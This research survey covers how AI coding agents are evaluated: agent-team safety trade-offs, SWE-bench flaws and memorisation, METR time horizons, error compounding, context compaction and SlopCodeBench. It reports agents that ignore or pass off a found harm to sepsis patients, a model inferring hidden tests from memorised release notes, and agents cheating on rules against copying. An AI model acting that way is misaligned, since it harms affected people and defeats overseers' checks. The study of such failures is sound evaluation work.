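*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders on the same software task. The manager divided the task into eight modules and assigned one to each coder. In the basic team, coders couldn't message each other, but everyone could see the shared files and run the code. All the agents in a team used the same model, and the researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Anthropic Claude models.

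One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, which the instructions described as fatal if missed. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the budget allowed at most 14 treatments among the 100 test patients. Because 28 of them had sepsis, the agents had to sacrifice one goal for the other. The other task was to write a news recommender that limited misinformation and reached a target for views, and no program could do both.

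The safety score was the share of cases caught on the sepsis task, and the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation on the news task. Teams mostly scored lower than single agents, but the gap varied widely by model and task. On the sepsis task, the team scored about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent with Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, about 35 points lower with Opus 4.6, and only 1 point lower with Sonnet 4.6. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will do from how its model does alone, or from a team's results on another task.

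Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else. They had another model read the transcripts and mark whether any agent had run the complete program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams ran the complete program and noticed harm less often than single agents did. When teams did notice harm, they were also less likely to try to fix it. Some agents ignored the problem, argued that it didn't need fixing, or said that another agent should deal with it.

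Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than basic teams on the sepsis task. After the researchers adjusted for differences in testing, noticing and fixing, the gap fell to 4 points. This doesn't prove that the three behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers observed the behaviours and did not assign them. On the news task, the same behaviours accounted for only 2 of the 12 points between single agents and teams, which could be due to chance. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a good candidate to explain the gap on the sepsis task, but a weak one on the news task.

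The researchers tried several ways of improving the teams. The table gives the average percentage-point gain in safety score over the basic team for the methods they analysed most closely.

| Arrangement | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, for comparison | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
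| Team with both document and lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The gains from the group chat on the sepsis task and from the safety lead on the news task could be due to chance.

The group chat's effect differed greatly between models. On the sepsis task, it recovered 54 of the roughly 60 points Mythos Preview had lost, but the Opus 4.6 team did slightly worse with the chat than without it. The chat let coders raise problems but made no one responsible for solving them. That was often enough with Mythos Preview, because its teams tested and fixed the whole program more like a single agent would.

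Review did not close the sepsis gap, whether each coder had a dedicated reviewer, the coders reviewed each other, or the manager reviewed everyone. In each arrangement, the author had to revise a module until the reviewer approved it. The failure of review may be partly explained by the fact that modules can be correct individually and still fail when assembled. This can't be the whole explanation, because none of the three arrangements helped reliably even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The transcript analysis that accounted for the gap did not cover the review arrangements, so why they failed is still unknown.

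Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety was also unreliable. The safety lead, by contrast, was one named coder who was responsible for the complete program and was allowed to change any file. Teams with a lead were more likely to test the program and fix the problems they found. The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, had little effect on testing. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document made coders choose more cautiously within their own modules, which would explain why the document and the lead worked best together.

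Even together they did not restore single-agent behaviour on the news task, where Opus 4.6 fell 8 points short. A higher safety score in this experiment also means exceeding the budget, because it requires catching more sepsis. The researchers took the single agent's compromise as their target, which is a judgement about what a well-behaved agent should do. The results concern a conflict between two stated goals in a short task, so they are indirect evidence about ordinary bugs in a weeks-long project.

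### Where an agent is unlike a human partner

People also fail to check the whole system. The pairs in Vanhanen and Lassenius's study neglected system testing, and Srinivasan and colleagues borrowed the idea of diffused responsibility from studies of human bystanders. The remedy is easier to apply to agents, though, because a developer can appoint a safety lead by adding a few lines to a prompt, then run the same job thirty times to see whether the change helped.

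Agents may be worse than people at providing a second point of view. Two colleagues have different training and have made different mistakes, so one may notice what the other overlooks. Two copies of one model may overlook the same problems, in which case the second copy's approval adds little. Srinivasan and colleagues did not mix models within a team, so their experiment doesn't show whether different models would check each other better.

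A human partner also learns. The pairs in the 400-hour projects were slow only at first, and programmers at Microsoft valued review partly because it meant more than one person understood each piece of code. An agent keeps only its saved notes, so if a developer approves its work without understanding it, the team may have nobody who knows why the code works as it does.

Pairs in the experiment by Arisholm and colleagues used 84% more working time than individuals, so human pairing has to catch a lot to justify the extra time. An agent reviewer doesn't take up a second developer's time, so it could be worth using even if it caught much less than a colleague would, as long as the team didn't respond by testing less.

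## What benchmarks of single tasks measure

Most published scores for coding agents come from benchmarks that give an agent one task, grade the result and then discard the code. The best known is SWE-bench, released in 2023. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task begins with a real issue (a bug report or feature request) that the project's developers have already resolved.

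### How a SWE-bench task works

One task comes from the web framework Django. The issue is that a login function queries the database even when there is no username to look up. The agent receives the issue and a snapshot of the repository from before the fix, and has to change the code. The developers fixed it with two lines that make the function return early if the username or password is missing.

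OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes grading with two sets of hidden tests. Tests in the first set fail on the snapshot and should pass once the issue is fixed. Tests in the second set already pass on the snapshot and must keep passing, which catches some regressions. The agent solves the task only if every test in both sets passes.

Some of the original tasks were vague or had faulty tests. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three to a task, and kept 500. Scores on this smaller set, SWE-bench Verified, became standard in announcements of new models.

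Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, calls the set-up realistic because the agent sees the old code and the issue, as a maintainer (a developer responsible for the project) would. But a maintainer also knows the project's history and can ask the person who reported the bug what they meant. The agent cannot ask anyone, and reviewers removed the vaguest issues, so the benchmark gives little information about how agents handle unclear requirements.

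A benchmark of single tasks also ends before anyone builds on the agent's code. It wouldn't penalise the duplicated tax calculation in the billing example, because no one needs to change the tax rules during the run. SlopCodeBench and similar benchmarks try to fill this gap by having agents extend their own earlier code.

The second set of tests can only catch regressions in behaviour that somebody thought to test. The week-four repair would probably have passed, because it removed the stray cents and no test covered the export it broke.

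The score also doesn't include the time needed to review the code, though review is quick for these tasks. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the developers' own fixes in a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks changed about 17 lines on average. A careful reader who covers 200 lines an hour would need about five minutes to review a fix of that length.

### Why SWE-bench Verified lost its value

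By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models, so it audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the reviewers found serious faults in the tests or description for 59.4% of the tasks.

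The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that only one implementation could pass. In a task from the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the task description. An agent that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that was not in the description. One task from SymPy, a mathematics library, describes a single bug, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three.

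Even if all 362 tasks outside the audit are sound, about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full benchmark, are faulty. Epoch AI had earlier put the share of flawed tasks at 5% to 10%. If no agent could legitimately solve the 82 faulty tasks, the highest valid score would be about 84%, and the leading models were already close to that.

The other problem is that some of the answers were in the models' training data, because the projects are public and developers train models on public code. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, to test what they had memorized. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced code from the original fixes, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a fix when given only the task's identifier.

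Faulty tests make this kind of memory more valuable. The tests for another Django task required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue didn't specify. GPT-5.2 recalled from Django's release notes that the parameter was added around that version, and reasoned that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. A model without that memory would have failed even if its fix was equally good.

OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of exposure. The audit doesn't show how much of the earlier progress came from memory, and OpenAI still thinks the older benchmark was a strong signal in the period after its release.

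Scores also depend on the harness. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records that performance improved significantly in February 2026 after Epoch upgraded its harness, the test environments and the limits on how much text a model could use. Small differences between organisations' scores may therefore have little to do with the models.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

A percentage score also becomes less informative as agents approach the maximum. METR instead uses a time horizon, which measures an agent's ability by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks the agent can complete.

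According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the first step is to pay professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks. METR averages the times of the successful attempts, and for some tasks it relies on estimates. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to its success rate. The curve can be written as:

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

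Here *t* is the time a human takes to do a task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the formula gives a success rate of one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. Suppose an agent has a horizon of 8 hours and β is 1. The formula then gives a success rate of 25% on 24-hour tasks and 80% on 2-hour tasks, so the agent's 80% horizon is 2 hours.

GPT-5's horizon, the task length at which it had a 50% chance of success, was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The 50% is an average across tasks, and the chance on a single task could be much higher or lower. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

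The horizon measures how difficult a task is, and METR warns against reading it as the time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A horizon of a week also doesn't mean that an agent can do a week of a colleague's job. The tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. METR compares the people it timed to new hires or freelancers, because they didn't know the code beforehand. Someone who already knew the project might finish the same work much sooner.

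METR's long tasks involve some of the dependence on earlier work that makes projects difficult. Like Peng and colleagues, METR doesn't treat a batch of independent jobs as one long task. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes another problem. But the tasks don't depend on decisions that other people made weeks earlier, such as the rounding rule in the billing example.

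### METR's November 2026 update

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and reported a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It also found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR published new results on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is 48 times as long as 50 minutes, but METR has changed its tasks since the first measurement.

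The new results appeared in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that measuring those capabilities is becoming harder. One reason is a shortage of long tasks. METR (2026) noted in a February progress report that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and by May it was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If an agent solves nearly every task, few failures remain for estimating the task length at which its success rate drops to half.

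Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. When METR (2026) enlarged the task set in January, only 5 of the 31 long tasks had measured human times.

Work that requires judgement is harder still to grade, because a program can't check the answer. The November update included some work of this kind, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a software design that will suit next month's features is a similar problem, since the quality of the choice only becomes apparent later.

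Two reanalyses suggest that the trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The analysis couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

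*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compares how long tasks take people with how difficult they are for AI, using results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that took 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

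### Benchmark tasks and real assignments

Companies, including OpenAI in *Research acceleration* (2026), have begun to publish success rates for work that their own staff give to agents. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex tasks involving inference code, which runs a model after training.

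If METR's horizon applied directly to OpenAI's work, agents would succeed at about half of week-long tasks. They actually reach that success rate on tasks closer to three hours long. Naam (2026) makes a similar comparison at 80% success in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed internally and 41 times as long as Google's.

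These ratios probably overstate the gap. Naam extrapolated the benchmark figures from a general index of AI capability, and METR did not measure them directly. Some real assignments may also be impossible to complete as written, an objection Naam discusses. Even so, a gap this large is a good reason not to plan a project around a time horizon.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, had six models do tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that rank highest on its index of AI capability.

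### Would a maintainer merge the change?

METR also tested whether changes that pass SWE-bench's tests are good enough for the projects they were written for. It recruited four maintainers from three of the projects and gave them 296 changes by AI agents, all but 31 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers either accepted each change or asked for revisions. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written each one.

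Maintainers can disagree about what counts as good code, so they also judged 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR scaled the agents' results to this baseline, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test score. They would have sent back roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the issue.

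Maintainers may request revisions to a change that is nearly ready, so METR also tried a looser standard, which counted a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The gap was about as large.

The agents were at a disadvantage in the comparison because they had a single attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after comments. However, maintainers were lenient in ignoring missing tests. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems and doesn't claim that agents are incapable of passing review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the measured gap may be out of date.

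METR found little sign of the opposite error, in which tests reject acceptable changes. Maintainers reviewed failed changes for 27 issues and would have accepted a change for only one of those issues. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, which covered the tasks that were hardest for a model and examined whether their tests could reject a correct solution. Even where a test has that flaw, the changes that agents wrote and METR studied could have failed it and also been wrong.

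Cognition, which sells a coding agent, built the FrontierCode benchmark to test whether a change is fit to merge. For the first version, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task, according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*. They also defined what "mergeable" means for their project, including the quality of the agent's tests and whether it kept to the job it was given. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the grading combines hidden tests with a maintainer's written checklist.

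Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. In November, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it, the highest score in Anthropic's comparison. The leading scores on SWE-bench Verified are far higher, but FrontierCode's tasks are also harder, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of stricter grading. The score also doesn't mean that maintainers would send back half of the model's everyday work.

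A checklist like this could catch some faults that tests miss. For example, a rule against unrelated changes might have caught the new invoice numbering in the billing example. The benchmark still grades each change when the agent writes it, so it can't measure how much work the code causes later.

### What a high score does license

The main advantage of these benchmarks is that researchers can keep the tasks fixed and repeat a run as often as their budget allows. In a company's records, an agent's success rate might rise because the agent improved or because people learned to give it easier work. On a fixed benchmark, a higher success rate means the agent improved, as long as the harness stays the same and the answers haven't leaked.

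The gains are also real, since in METR's study newer models' changes passed the tests more often and maintainers accepted them more often. Acceptance may have risen more slowly than test scores, by about 10 percentage points a year, but the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that led the field at their release. METR also considers the gap between test results and acceptance a reason to be slightly less surprised that developers in its early-2025 trial worked more slowly with AI.

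If an agent scores well on fresh SWE-bench-style tasks, a team can expect it to fix most clearly described bugs in code with good tests. If one agent scores much higher than another in the same harness, that is good evidence that it will do such work better. The team should still expect to review the changes and send some back.

An agent with a 50% horizon of a week is worth trying on large, self-contained jobs whose results are easy to check, such as translating a program that already has thorough tests into another language. The agent may well fail, so the team needs to be able to discard the attempt without losing much. It should succeed much more often on jobs of an hour or two. Neither success rate predicts how the agent will do on a chain of dependent jobs, where errors can compound.

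The billing team could reasonably have expected an agent with a high score to produce working credit notes from a complete specification. But their specification was missing the accountant's rounding rule, and these benchmarks don't test whether an agent would notice the omission and ask about it.

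## Experiments on long chains of steps and long conversations

Suppose a job takes 50 steps, each depending on the one before, and an agent gets each step right 98% of the time. If nobody repairs an error, the job succeeds about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). If the agent catches and fixes half of its errors, each step ends up right 99% of the time, and the job succeeds about 61% of the time.

The first figure assumes that steps succeed or fail independently, that they are equally hard, and that errors are permanent. None of these assumptions holds in real projects, and the differences can make failure more or less likely.

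Steps in one project tend to succeed or fail together because they share the same code and specification. Suppose every step succeeds in half of an agent's projects, and 96% of steps succeed in the other half. The average is still 98%, but the agent now completes about 56% of its projects. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) found this pattern in ALFWorld, where agents do chores in a simulated home. For both models tested, multiplying the success rates of single steps underestimated the success rate of any chain longer than a few steps.

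Uneven difficulty within a project has the opposite effect. If 49 steps each succeed 99% of the time and one succeeds half the time, the average is again 98%, but the whole job succeeds 31% of the time. The hard step could easily be choosing the data layout that everything else will use.

The assumption about recovery probably matters most in software, since an agent can run its code, read the error and try again. Galanti (2026) reports in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse* that models lost accuracy as chains of unfamiliar reasoning steps grew longer, and that the decline largely disappeared when they could write, run and revise code. But an agent can only repair errors it notices, and running the tests would not have revealed the broken export in the billing example.

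### Nine models on a hidden chain

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested how success declines with the number of steps, using nine models and 10,664 runs of four artificial tasks. In three of the tasks, the model works through a sequence of operations, such as changes to account balances, and reports the result. In the fourth, an agent has to reach the end of a hidden chain of nodes. It can find each node only by inspecting the one before, so it can't plan the route in advance. The table shows how often five of the models reached the end.

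| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |

Mittal concludes that success follows a geometric law, *r*^*H*, where *r* is the chance of getting one step right and *H* is the number of steps. This curve fitted better than a straight line or a sudden drop in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. That comparison doesn't show that the curve fits well, and on the hidden chain several models declined faster than a geometric curve would. Qwen2.5-72B completed 87% of the 8-step chains, so under the geometric law it should have completed about 76% of the 16-step chains, but it completed 13%. The samples also look small, because every result on this task is a multiple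 of one fifteenth after rounding.

In the longer runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third, and models rarely recovered after a first error. These results fit better with one mistake causing errors in later steps than with every step having the same risk of error.

Mittal also projects success rates for well-known benchmarks, but the projections don't follow from the law. With the reported average of 0.61 per step, the law gives about 2% for an eight-step task, while the article gives 42%.

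The hidden chain doesn't represent software work well, because the agent can inspect nodes but has nothing like a test suite to reveal a wrong turn. The models are also old or small by late-2026 standards. A stronger model did much better over more steps on real bug reports. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Coherence Collapse* that GPT-5 resolved 66% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with an average of about 31 tool calls. Many of those calls were probably searches or failed commands that the agent could repeat, so its success rate per call could be lower than the roughly 98.7% it would need if any failed call ruined the task.

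### Runs that last for hours

Agents can now work productively for far longer than 16 steps. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents up to ten hours to write code that reproduces a research paper, and up to six hours to rebuild a command-line program from its documentation and a copy they could run but not read. When the harness compacted the conversation every 160,000 tokens, OpenAI's models went through an average of 15 to 28 compactions per run. GPT-5.4 showed no decline even in runs with 16 or more compactions. With that setting, it earned about 59% of the marks on the research papers, counting only runs that produced a valid submission. Partial progress earns marks, so 59% is not the share of jobs the agent finished.

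In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), most of the spending went to the last hour of runs and to tasks that the models never solved. Runs with long streaks of repeated commands tended to score lower.

Runs that fail often go wrong early. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) examined 47 failed runs by coding agents, continuing each from different points to estimate the chance that it could still succeed. The median decisive step came 28% of the way through the run. In one 100-step run on a Django task, the decisive step was step 17, and the agent didn't edit the repository until step 65. In 40 of the runs, the agent could react to an explicit sign of failure that appeared after its first edit. In the other seven, it usually submitted a wrong fix without any such sign.

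Errors can also build up in the work itself. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 models edit documents 20 times, in pairs of requests where the second reversed the first. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into one file per category and then merge the files, which should restore the original. Each edit took place in a fresh session, so losing track of a long conversation couldn't explain the errors.

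Across 52 kinds of document, three leading models of early 2026 lost an average of about 25% of the content. Python code was the exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it without loss. The average damage grew more slowly than simple compounding predicts. Claude Opus 4.6 kept 94.2% of the content after two edits. Losing the same share every two edits would have left 55% after twenty, but the model kept 73.1%. One plausible reason is that fragile documents were damaged early while robust ones stayed mostly intact, as with the hard and easy projects in the arithmetic above.

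### Early guesses that stay in the conversation

Developers rarely state every requirement in their first message. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, studied what happens when requirements arrive one at a time. They split 600 complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one example, the user first asks how long it will take until Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then adds in later messages that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes.

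The 15 models averaged about 90% with the complete instruction and 65% when it arrived in pieces. GPT-4.1's score on short Python functions fell from 96.6% to 72.6%. When all the pieces arrived in one message, models kept about 95% of their original performance, so rewording the instructions wasn't the main cause of the drop.

The models could still solve most of the tasks, but much less consistently. Their best attempts were only 16% worse than before, while the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled. Models often answered before they had enough information, guessed the missing facts, and then kept building on those answers after the user supplied the real ones.

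Repeating all the requirements in a final message raised GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks from 59.1% to 76.6%, still well below the 93.0% it achieved when given the complete instruction at the start. The earlier wrong answers were still in the conversation, which may explain the remaining gap. A developer who has clarified a request several times might therefore do better to start a new session with the full specification.

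These 2025 models were talking to a simulated user and couldn't run their code to discover a bad guess. A more recent test, *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), found the problem still widespread in systems that look up documents before answering, but for some of those systems, much of the loss came from the rewording alone. Neither experiment shows how large the effect is for a current coding agent with a test suite.

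### What summaries leave out

An instruction can also disappear when the conversation outgrows the context window. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), Claude Code starts compacting the conversation into a summary about 13,000 tokens before the usable limit. Each later summary builds on the previous one. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that repeated compaction can only discard more, so a rule missing from one summary won't reappear in the next unless the agent finds it on disk or the user repeats it.

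Waiting longer before compacting also has a drawback, because models tend to use information less well as the context grows. Salle and colleagues tested the effect of this choice by having agents compact at points ranging from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The setting did not measurably affect scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whose context windows hold about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored 38% on the research papers with the earliest compaction and about 60% when it compacted at 260,000 tokens or later.

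Mittal found that shortening the history made performance decline faster as tasks grew longer. Much of the difference is probably because a coding agent can reread its own code after a compaction, whereas Mittal's agents depended on what remained in the conversation.

Rules about how to work are harder to recover from code. In the rebuilding task, the opening prompt told agents not to copy the original program, not to use the internet, and to write an original implementation. Salle and colleagues had another model check which of these rules each summary still contained. On average, summaries omitted 0.92 of the three rules after the first compaction and 1.93 after the tenth, even though the harness had instructed the model to keep the user's constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. Part of the rise over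 a run may be due to the mix of models, since those that compacted most often, and so wrote more of the later summaries, also tended to omit more rules.

An agent can leave a rule out of a summary and still follow it. In these runs, cheating began before the first compaction, so rules missing from summaries can't explain why it started. An agent that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to include it in a summary.

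Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions between developers and Claude Code. The summaries preserved 81% of the 269 constraints users had stated. They lost only 6% of feature requirements, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. If someone on the billing project had told the agent not to touch invoice numbering, that instruction would have been among the most likely to be lost. The analysis doesn't show how often a lost instruction led to bad code. With a second model as judge, the overall loss was 24.5% instead of 19%.

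An earlier 2026 test by Wang and colleagues, mostly on open-weight models, found that only about 17% of user constraints survived. Many were prohibitions, such as a ban on deleting emails without confirmation, so differences in both the instructions and the models may explain some of the gap.

Some harnesses now try to protect the original wording. Mistral's coding agent puts the user's earlier messages back into the context next to the summary, according to *Harness Engineering*. *AutoCompact* (2026) describes a method that trains an agent to choose when to compact and always keeps the original task unchanged. Google's Gemini CLI has the model check its summary for missing information, according to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026). The first two approaches look safer for a rule like the accountant's because they don't rely on the model recognising that the rule matters. However, keeping only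 the first prompt doesn't protect instructions the user gives later.

### More requirements in the opening prompt

Agents can also struggle with instructions that are clearly visible in the prompt. *Constraint decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026) varied the number of structural requirements in the opening prompt. It did not study session length, although its title suggests gradual forgetting over a session.

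The agents built the same web service each time, with 19 operations for handling articles, comments and users. At the lowest level, the prompt specified only the web framework. Higher levels added one or more of three requirements: a four-layer architecture, a particular database, and a particular library for accessing it. The same 291 checks measured the service's behaviour at every level.

Eight combinations of model and harness passed more than half of the checks at the lowest level. By the highest level, their pass rates had fallen by an average of 30 percentage points, with drops ranging from about 14 to 45 points. GPT-5.2's pass rate fell from 78% to 49% and then 27%, but recovered to 48% at the highest level.

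The kind of requirement mattered more than the number of requirements. Requiring the PostgreSQL database lowered scores by about 19 points, the simpler SQLite by 14, and the layered architecture by 9, while the database library made almost no difference. Agents seldom ignored the requirements. When Dente and colleagues stopped penalising structural violations, the average decline shrank only from 30 points to 28, so most of the loss came from code that had the right structure but didn't work properly.

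This result is relevant to long projects because they accumulate requirements of this sort. In 20 further tasks, agents had to restore missing features in existing code that already had a layered design and a database. GPT-5.2 fully succeeded on about half of them. That suggests the difficulty isn't limited to new projects, although this part of the study couldn't separate the effect of the structure from the difficulty of the features.

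### Finding the right code and losing the fix

To learn how agents fail, Kim and colleagues compared 16,758 runs with the developers' own fixes, noting which files each agent opened and which functions it changed. In two of the three harnesses they studied, the five more capable models edited the right functions but changed them incorrectly in 60% to 69% of their failures on SWE-bench Verified.

Kim and colleagues sorted 914 such failures from one harness by cause. The largest group, about 40%, was what they call coherence collapse, in which an agent reaches the right code and then loses its own progress. In most of these cases, the agent edited the right file at least three times, but none of the edits survived into its final submission. Those edits may all have been wrong, even though they were in the right file.

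A smaller subgroup of 97 runs gives better evidence of lost progress, because an earlier edit closely resembled the developers' fix and, in five runs, was identical to it. One agent running Qwen3-32B had to make Django skip a length check when a text field had no maximum length. It wrote the correct fix at step 34. Fourteen steps later it made the same change again, but replaced a larger block of code and deleted an unrelated line that the field needed.

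The repeated, unsuccessful editing accounted for 10.5% of these failures in the shortest quarter of runs and 52.9% in the longest quarter. This editing may have made the runs longer, however, since an agent that keeps trying takes more steps. About 10% to 11% of runs spoiled a nearly correct fix, whatever their length, so a filling context window probably doesn't explain that subgroup.

The pattern also depends on the benchmark. On a second set of tasks in four programming languages, wrong edits to the right functions made up no more than a third of any model's failures, and agents more often missed the relevant files or functions.

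Kim and colleagues propose saving a checkpoint whenever an edit passes the tests, so that a later edit can't destroy it. The five fixes identical to the official solution all passed when the researchers submitted them for grading, as expected. In ordinary work, a checkpoint would help only if the team or the agent had already written a test that could identify the correct fix.

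## Experiments in which agents build on earlier code

On a long project, the code an agent submits becomes the starting point for the next change. Single-task benchmarks such as SWE-bench don't measure the effect of this, but in four newer sets of experiments, agents had to build on code that an agent had written.

Such code could cause trouble for two reasons. It might work but be messy and hard to change, like the duplicated tax calculation in the billing example. Or it might already be broken, like the export that left out invoices, so that the next agent builds on a fault. It matters which one causes the trouble, because a team would address the first by asking for cleaner code and the second by testing more.

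### One program, several requests

In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents write a program and then keep extending it. "Slop" is slang for low-quality AI output in large amounts. The benchmark has 36 problems, each with three to eight stages called checkpoints, for a total of 196. The agent starts each problem in an empty folder. At each checkpoint it gets a new specification and a new session, keeping its files but not its earlier conversation.

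The `code_search` problem asks for a command-line tool that searches source code. It has five checkpoints:

1. Search Python files for exact text or for regular expressions, a notation for describing text patterns.
2. Search JavaScript and C++ files too.
3. Match the structure of code as well as its text. A pattern can contain placeholders such as `$X`, and a placeholder that appears twice must match the same text both times.
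4. Add rules for selecting parts of the code, and fix matches automatically.
5. Add Go, Rust and Java.

An agent that writes its whole program around Python will have to rework much of it at the second and fifth checkpoints. Text search is enough for the first two checkpoints, but the third needs a parser, which works out the code's structure. The first specification has a small hint that more languages might follow, because each search rule has a `languages` field that accepts only Python, but it has no hint of structural matching.

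The specifications define only the program's inputs and outputs, so the agent decides how to organise the code. Hidden tests run the program from outside. Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark, rates `code_search` as one of the easy problems.

### Few checkpoints passed in full

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, each in a command-line harness such as Claude Code or Codex. The table shows the share of checkpoints that each of six of these models passed under three standards. "All tests" includes the tests from earlier checkpoints. "Core tests" covers only behaviour that the new specification states or shows.

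| Model | All tests | New tests only | Core tests only | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | $1.51 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 26.0% | 60.7% | $0.66 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 18.9% | 51.0% | $0.74 |
| Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% | $3.17 |
| Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 65.8% | $2.17 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 28.1% | $0.34 |

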